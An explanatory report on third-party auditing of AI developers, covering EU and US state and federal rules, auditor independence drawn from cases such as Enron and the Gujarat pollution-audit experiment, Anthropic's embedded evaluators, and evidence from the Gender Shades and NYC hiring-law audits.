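Some newer schemes add tests of the product. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate called AIUC-1 and retests AI agents every quarter. Quarterly tests could catch a change that a yearly audit would miss. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance and so benefits if that market grows, but also warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results.

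American companies can also use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind and reports that state lawmakers use it as a baseline. The framework is voluntary, so an auditor can fail a company for not following it only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy has made it binding.

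### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider has to show that the system conforms to the act, and there are two main ways to do this.

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own compliance. It verifies that its quality management system meets the act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the way it designed and monitors the system matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. This procedure applies to most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit. It doesn't require an outside auditor's approval, although the authorities can investigate later.

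The Annex VII procedure uses a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products. It assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. It can ask for access to the model, including the weights, but only after trying every other reasonable way to check conformity. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and returns for periodic audits. The provider must report changes that could affect the result.

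This second route combines a process audit with an audit of one system, like the joint audits in the previous section. Among the listed uses, it applies only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and providers of those systems can often assess themselves instead if they have fully applied the official European technical standards. AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the usual assessment for that product, with the AI requirements added.

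A notified body could therefore certify that a particular version of a system meets the act's requirements, but those requirements are broad. The act asks for "an appropriate level of accuracy", for example, and a suitable level for sorting job applications may be far too low for identifying a criminal suspect. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into numbers and procedures, but they have taken longer to write than the EU planned.

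The 2024 act scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were late.

Neither annex applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers have separate duties and can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they meet those duties. Under the code, a developer of one of the most capable models should write a safety framework, then regularly assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is good enough. The developer makes both assessments itself and reports to the EU's AI Office. Outside evaluators should also test these models under the code, with exceptions such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

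### Illinois and California

American states have gone further towards requiring audits of frontier developers. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but not to hire an auditor. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

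The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with one section of the act, which contains two very different kinds of duty.

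Some are easy to test:

- The developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day it releases the model.
- It has to send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule.
- It has to review its framework at least once a year.

An auditor can check each of these against a calendar.

The duties on the framework's content are much looser. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the precautions it takes and the risks of internal use. A framework would fail if it left out a subject, but apparently not if it covered all ten and set its thresholds absurdly high. The developer even chooses its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, since the framework describes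 that too.

This law also requires the developer to follow the framework it has written, so an auditor examines conduct as well as paperwork. Skipping a committee review that the framework requires would violate both the company's policy and the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

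The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations" and the reasons for them. The act defines neither phrase. If a company's committee reviewed 11 of 12 releases on time, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might not, especially if the twelfth model was the most dangerous. Financial auditors also use the word "material", but they have decades of court cases and guidance on which errors would matter to an investor. AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. In the report, the auditor must also explain their methods and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so readers won't have to rely on a single phrase.

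Amendments can also make it unclear which rule to test against. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Suppose it drops a rule on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that the old rule would have blocked, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Until then, the public would be reading a rule that the company no longer applied. The act doesn't specify which version governs a release during the gap, so an auditor should report the result under both.

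The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff, which often reveal what the documents leave out. A determined auditor might argue that the audit has to include interviews, because the act requires it to be consistent with generally accepted standards.

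Under the Illinois law, the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who started in January 2028 could judge the design of a company's controls but would have almost no record of compliance with that law to examine. Companies already have to follow a framework under California's law, and an auditor could use those earlier records as background. The Illinois law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, but the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

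An auditor working within these limits might truthfully sign this statement: "The company published every required document on time and followed its own framework for 11 of its 12 releases. We describe the exception below. We have not judged whether the framework is strict enough."

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work.

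The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists the deadlines that the White House then published:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
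| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to hold a meeting at which an independent committee of the board reviews compliance | End of January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December and keep its promise even if the auditor never finished a report.

An auditor can at least test "Hire an external auditor" by checking whether each company has one on 1 January. "Aim to hold a meeting" is too vague to test, because a company that holds no meeting can still claim that it aimed to.

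The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors could use that month, January, to learn how the companies work. But the companies will be writing the standards at the same time, and they may be tempted to ask the auditors for help. Desai points out that a firm that helped design a company's controls would have trouble judging them objectively.

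Desai thinks that because the accord doesn't define who can conduct the assessments or what independence means, two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Each company will also write its own standards, which would make the results even harder to compare. A company with demanding standards might report several failures while one with easy standards reported none.

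### Compliance or adequacy?

That comparison is central to a dispute about what auditors should judge. They could check only whether a company followed its framework, as the Illinois law mostly requires, or they could also judge whether the framework is good enough.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require both, but from different auditors and for partly different companies.

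| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by their totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Question | Did the developer substantially comply with its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
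| Auditor | A competent and independent third party | An organisation licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department |
| Timing | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The government and the developer at the same time |

The largest developers would have to undergo both. The lower tier depends partly on spending, so it would cover some companies that the Illinois law misses. For example, a company that had spent $2 billion on development and earned $60 million would need a compliance audit under the bill but not under the Illinois law.

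The bill would give compliance auditors better access than Illinois does, since it explicitly includes staff and systems as well as documents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency and auditing, and it targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. If it passed, the Illinois audits might never start.

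In September, OpenAI began supporting parts of the bill, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessments. As of early September, LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action after its referral to two committees on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

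#### The case for judging compliance only

Two competent auditors who see the same records should usually agree on whether a committee met before a release, but they might never agree on whether the company's idea of acceptable risk was right. A company also needs to know in advance what will count as a failure, and a court that imposes a fine needs a rule the company could have followed.

The science of measuring AI risk is still weak. The Center for Democracy & Technology says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. An auditor who declares a framework adequate may therefore be presenting a guess as a finding.

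How much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear is a political question, and a private firm paid by the developer is an odd choice to answer it. On this view, companies should publish their frameworks so that legislators, researchers and voters can criticise them, and auditors should check whether companies follow the frameworks, since the public can't find that out alone.

The *FRONTIER Act* shows how hard it would be to write a good test of adequacy. It defines precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of catastrophe is below

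$20 billion / $2 trillion = 1%.

One respected expert might put the chance at 0.1% and another at 3%, and no document in the company's files would show which was right. The definition also lets a more profitable model carry more risk. If the benefits were $40 billion, the limit would rise to 2%.

#### The case for judging adequacy too

If a company writes its own framework and auditors check only whether it complied, the safest course for the company is to promise very little. Suppose one developer promises 50 specific checks on every model and misses two, while a competitor promises five vague ones and misses none. The competitor will get the cleaner report, although it may be much less careful. After a few years of such reports, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to make its framework vaguer.

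Public criticism may not prevent this, because the most important details are often in internal procedures, test results and redacted passages. The auditor has already seen this evidence, which is some of the company's most sensitive, so it seems wasteful to forbid the auditor from commenting on whether the precautions work.

Readers will still draw conclusions about safety from a compliance audit. Few people who learn that a developer "passed an independent audit" will ask whether the auditor judged the framework itself or only checked whether the company followed it. If the framework is poor, an accurate report of full compliance could make the public less safe by reassuring people.

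Supporters of adequacy judgements can also point to the *FRONTIER Act* to answer the complaint that these judgements have no fixed criterion. Under the Act, an organisation applying for a licence would have to submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods. The government could grant the licence only if every part of the plan was adequate. The organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. That risk would give assessors a strong reason not to approve a weak framework, and perhaps a reason to be too cautious. Two licensed organisations could still use different plans and reach different verdicts on the same developer.

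#### Turning one question into the other

The case for auditing adequacy as well as compliance seems stronger, mainly because companies have an incentive to write weak frameworks. But the auditor should report the two separately, because a single grade would not show whether a company had broken good rules or followed bad ones. The compliance finding can be a yes or no for each rule. For adequacy, the auditor should state the assumptions behind the opinion, such as the estimated chance of catastrophe, so that readers who disagree with them can reach their own conclusion.

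Government rules can also turn part of the question of whether a framework is adequate into something an auditor can check. The *FRONTIER Act* would require the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of becoming law. Suppose, for example, officials decided that every developer must run a trial with beginners, and must add safeguards unless it is 95% confident that the increase in success is below 10 points. An auditor could then compare each framework with that rule. People could still dispute the 10-point threshold with the government, but auditors could check whether companies had followed the rule without settling that dispute.

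## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

Even a precise rule does little good if the auditor has a reason to overlook a breach. Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends for work on the company whose failures it may have to report.

### How a client influences its auditor

A developer can get a favourable audit without asking for one. Suppose it needs an outside auditor every year and interviews three firms, one of which recently published a harsh report on a competitor. The developer hires one of the other two, perhaps because it is cheaper, but all three firms see the choice and may conclude that harsh reports lose clients.

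The contract then sets the audit's scope. The winning firm might like to examine the developer's internal models, but it doesn't insist because a rival would have agreed to look only at the public chatbot. Desai, whose own firm sells AI audits, warns that customers may mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

An audit firm needs the developer's staff to find logs and sit for interviews. The staff might answer a friendly auditor within an hour but take a week to answer a suspicious one, which matters a lot if the audit lasts only eight weeks.

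An auditor who finds that a developer's safety committee approved a model two days after its release has to decide whether to call this a material or a minor deviation. The developer will read that decision shortly before it chooses next year's auditor. The developer may also have the right to remove passages from the report. An auditor who expects an argument over a paragraph may tone it down in advance, and readers won't know that it was changed.

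A good reputation gives the auditor a reason to resist, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose the auditor expects a profit of $200,000 a year from this client for four more years, or $800,000 in total. It thinks a damaging finding would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, so honesty has an expected cost of $400,000. If it softens the finding and somebody exposes this, it will lose other business worth $10 million. Softening the finding pays if the chance of exposure is below

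$400,000 / $10 million = 4%.

The numbers are invented, but the chance of exposure could easily be that low when most of the evidence is confidential. Auditors are more likely to give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt than to make this calculation consciously.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

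That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partners who ran the audit. To judge an AI auditor's independence, it therefore helps to ask how much the lead auditor's career depends on the client, as well as what share of the firm's revenue the client provides.

Andersen's audit business ended in 2002 after a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, cites the collapse as evidence that auditors put their reputations at stake. But Andersen had the same reputation to lose while it was approving Enron's accounts, and the threat of ruin deters auditors only if they expect bad work to be discovered.

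Enron also drew attention to what accountants call the expectation gap. Many investors take a clean audit to mean that a company is sound and free of fraud. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no errors large enough to matter, and they can miss a clever fraud. Both the client and the auditor can profit from this gap, because the client pays for the public's confidence in the report, while the auditor is responsible only for the claims in it. The gap may be wider for AI auditors, since there is less agreement about what an AI audit includes.

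### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to change auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Under the rules, auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

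The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | A flat $900 in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
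| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers' |

To compare the two systems, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants with ordinary audits. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit makes a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean.

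Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new system than under the ordinary one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

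About six months after the last audits, the experimental plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

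Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the experimental plants rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but they did not randomise that part. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could undo the effect of higher fees with a bribe, and repeated measurements would be a weak deterrent if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

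#### What carries over to AI

The experiment gives good reason to expect that AI auditors, too, would report differently if the company they audit neither chose nor paid them. It also gives reason not to rely on certificates and term limits for auditors, since Gujarat already had both.

Some parts would be harder to copy. An engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings, but there is no number for whether a company's precautions are adequate. Rerunning a test on an AI model could be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. Repeated checks would therefore suit test scores and release dates much better than judgements about risk.

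Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and few auditors are qualified to examine them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. An AI auditor may also need months to understand a new developer, while a pollution auditor could measure a new plant in a day.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits. Truthful reports gave plants a reason to clean up because they expected a penalty. An accurate report on an AI developer might change much less if nobody could act on it. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

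### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that companies should slow down improvements in their models' abilities and let outsiders confirm that they are taking enough time over safety. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

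The proposal responds to a weakness in companies' own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

According to Krywko, the evaluators would have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

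In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

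METR comes close to meeting the financial part of that test. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, some of whom have given to AVERI. It is also well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and it can't do this kind of work without their permission. METR might lose its access if it angered Anthropic, so even with no fee at stake, it could still face a weaker form of the pressure to keep a client happy.

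A consulting firm such as Accenture faces different pressures because it may want to sell other services to the companies it evaluates, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Desai recommends that assessors disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start.

#### Friendship

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

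METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The blogger Gyges, who thinks METR can't be a meaningful check, quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

METR publicly criticised Anthropic in its May and November reviews, but neither review shows how the evaluators will behave after two years of socialising with Anthropic's staff. The team had not yet moved in by May and had been there only weeks by November. METR could reduce the danger that these relationships bias its reviews by rotating its staff and having colleagues who never visit Anthropic review each draft.

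#### Redactions

Chiodo also objected to the redactions, telling Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects Anthropic to choose what to remove for political and commercial reasons.

Chiodo's objection seems too strong, because some details are dangerous to publish. But "proprietary" is a broad category, and the company decides what belongs in it. Anthropic has also promised not to remove unfavourable findings, but it can still remove the evidence behind them. METR said that the redactions in its spring report on four companies did not matter to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. The November report drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic's heavy redactions to it were a bigger problem.

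METR found that some of them were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. It also thought much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

A company could answer Edwards by letting somebody else, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, settle disputes over redactions. Alternatively, a regulator could receive the full report at the same time as the company, as it would for adequacy assessments under the *FRONTIER Act*. The public would still have to trust somebody, but not only the company and the evaluator it chose.

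#### Staff and authority

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that developed the system. By that standard, six people could not audit a company with thousands of employees. The standard is probably stricter than necessary, since auditors in other fields examine samples and hire specialists as needed. Still, six evaluators will have to leave out most of what goes on at Anthropic.

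Anthropic can also take away any authority the outside evaluators have, which Gyges considers a fatal weakness. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but it rests on the company's own commitment. Amodei compares the evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. Even legal authority may not prevent capture, since critics accused embedded bank supervisors of being too deferential before the 2008 financial crisis.

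*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal or other legislation on frontier AI, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. A law could stop a company from ending the arrangement when it became inconvenient, but it would do less to make evaluators independent if each company could still choose its own.

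### Ways to make auditors more independent

Several remedies are available, and each deals with a different source of pressure.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The fear of losing a fee | The company may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few qualified auditors, who each need time to learn |
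| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the client | Friendships and fees |
| Accreditation | Incompetence | A competent auditor can still soften a finding |
| A supervisor of auditors | The chance of getting away with it | The supervisor needs experts, access and its own independence |
| Legal protection for researchers | The company's control over who tests and publishes | Researchers see only what the public can see |

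Funding is probably the easiest to change. A 0.2% levy on the revenue of a developer that brings in $500 million a year would raise $1 million a year, the lower end of what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. The developers shouldn't run the fund themselves, because they would all prefer lenient auditors. Public funding is also risky, because a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly could cut the auditors' budget.

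Donations can create pressure in the opposite direction, because people who give to an organisation out of fear of AI may be disappointed by a reassuring report. There is little sign of this so far, since METR has repeatedly judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

**Random assignment** would have to allow for the small number of auditors. If four firms were qualified to audit a developer and one had helped design its controls, a regulator could draw from the other three. The chosen firm might serve a single three-year term, long enough to learn how the company works. With no renewal to lose, its cost of honesty, $400,000 in the earlier sum, would fall to almost nothing unless it hoped to sell the company something else. A longer term would give the auditor more time to learn about the company but also more time to befriend its staff, so the regulator would have to balance the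 two.

**Cooling-off periods** stop auditors from moving straight into jobs with their clients. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule would make sense for AI, but it could discourage good people from becoming auditors, because AI developers are the main employers of people with the skills auditors need.

**Legal protection** would help researchers who test models without a company's invitation. A developer's terms of use may let it close the account of someone who tries to break a model's safeguards, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit. A law could protect people who test in good faith, take care with private data and report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. These researchers can publish what they find because they don't depend on the company for fees or special access. However, they can't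 check a release log or an internal model.

### Registers and licences

Accreditation is where American states have started. Their laws often call AI auditors independent verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition, which gave lawmakers information on the subject and testified for the California bills, describes three measures from 2026:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards and procedures for these organisations.
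- California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

A register lets the state see who does audits and, if the law allows, remove those who do them badly, but it doesn't by itself show that an auditor is competent. A licence can require proof of skill, although the 2020 report doubted that one licence could cover so many methods. The California approach could combine the two if the working groups write demanding standards and the state makes registered auditors follow them.

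If "audit" is defined broadly, the ban on unregistered audits could also apply to a university researcher who tests a chatbot for bias. A definition limited to paid work for a client would avoid this.

Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. These are reasonable requests, but strict requirements would also favor firms like Desai's, which already sells accredited audits, over new competitors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". That could happen if a state's approval made weak audits look more trustworthy than they were.

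### Checking the auditor's work

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, a non-profit board has supervised American financial auditors. It decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The companies still choose and pay their auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the securities regulator supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

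A supervisor of AI auditors could recheck their work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It might pick a fifth of each year's audits at random and send a second team to rerun some tests, compare release dates with approvals, and repeat a few interviews. If the second team caught half of the softened findings in the audits it rechecked, the chance of exposure in the earlier calculation would be 10%. Softening a finding would then have an expected cost of $1 million, against a gain of $400,000.

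The second team would need the same access as the first, so the supervisor would need the power to compel the developer to provide it. The supervisor should also check how well auditors protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

The supervisor could be captured too, particularly if it hired most of its staff from AI companies. It would help outsiders notice if the supervisor published how often its second teams disagreed with the auditors. If they never disagreed in five years, either the auditors were excellent or the supervisor checked too little, and legislators could appoint an outside reviewer to find out which.

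## What audits in use have found and changed

Even a competent, independent auditor can write a report that nobody acts on. It therefore helps to judge a scheme by whether audits took place, whether they found failures, and whether anybody then changed anything. The clearest improvement so far followed an audit that no law required, while the first law to require bias audits of commercial software produced very few.

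### Face analysis

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a model audit of three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold Face++. The researchers didn't need the companies' permission, because any customer could send pictures to the products. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by gender and skin type.

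The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed widely between groups. Each made mistakes on fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but on between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* the following year. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

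| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, did worse than any of them, which suggests that public criticism made a difference. This isn't proof, because Amazon and Kairos may have started from a worse position. The second test also used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have improved more on pictures like these than on others. But drops this large, so soon after public criticism, are unlikely to be a coincidence.

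The audit covered one narrow task. It didn't examine why the companies had missed the problem, or whether they had since changed how they test other products. That would have required a process audit. Recognising everybody equally well also doesn't prevent a product from being used to spy on people.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

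The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software passes 400 of the men and 300 of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75.

The group with the highest selection rate always has a ratio of 1. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this software would need a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing the figure.

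Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. Auditors of these tools compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers, which matters if the employer interviews only them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the top 100 candidates are 70 men and 30 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 3% / 7%, or about 0.43.

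#### Few audits, and mostly good results

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for published audits from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

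Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other 95% broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers judge this for themselves. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, decided that the law didn't apply, or doesn't use such software at all. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

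Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.75 could help the plaintiff win. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

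In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the public could no longer compare the two.

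Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could often reverse a good result, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the software selects 400 of 1,000 men, 350 of 1,000 women, and 60 of 300 applicants who didn't state their sex. Without that last group, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.875. If all 300 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 410 out of 1,300, or 31.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.79. This assumption is extreme, but an auditor who has only the employer's records can't rule it out.

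#### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city's consumer protection agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked companies.

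The agency had depended on complaints, which suited this law poorly because applicants rejected by the software may never learn that the employer used it. In their 2024 study, Wright and colleagues said they knew of no complaints.

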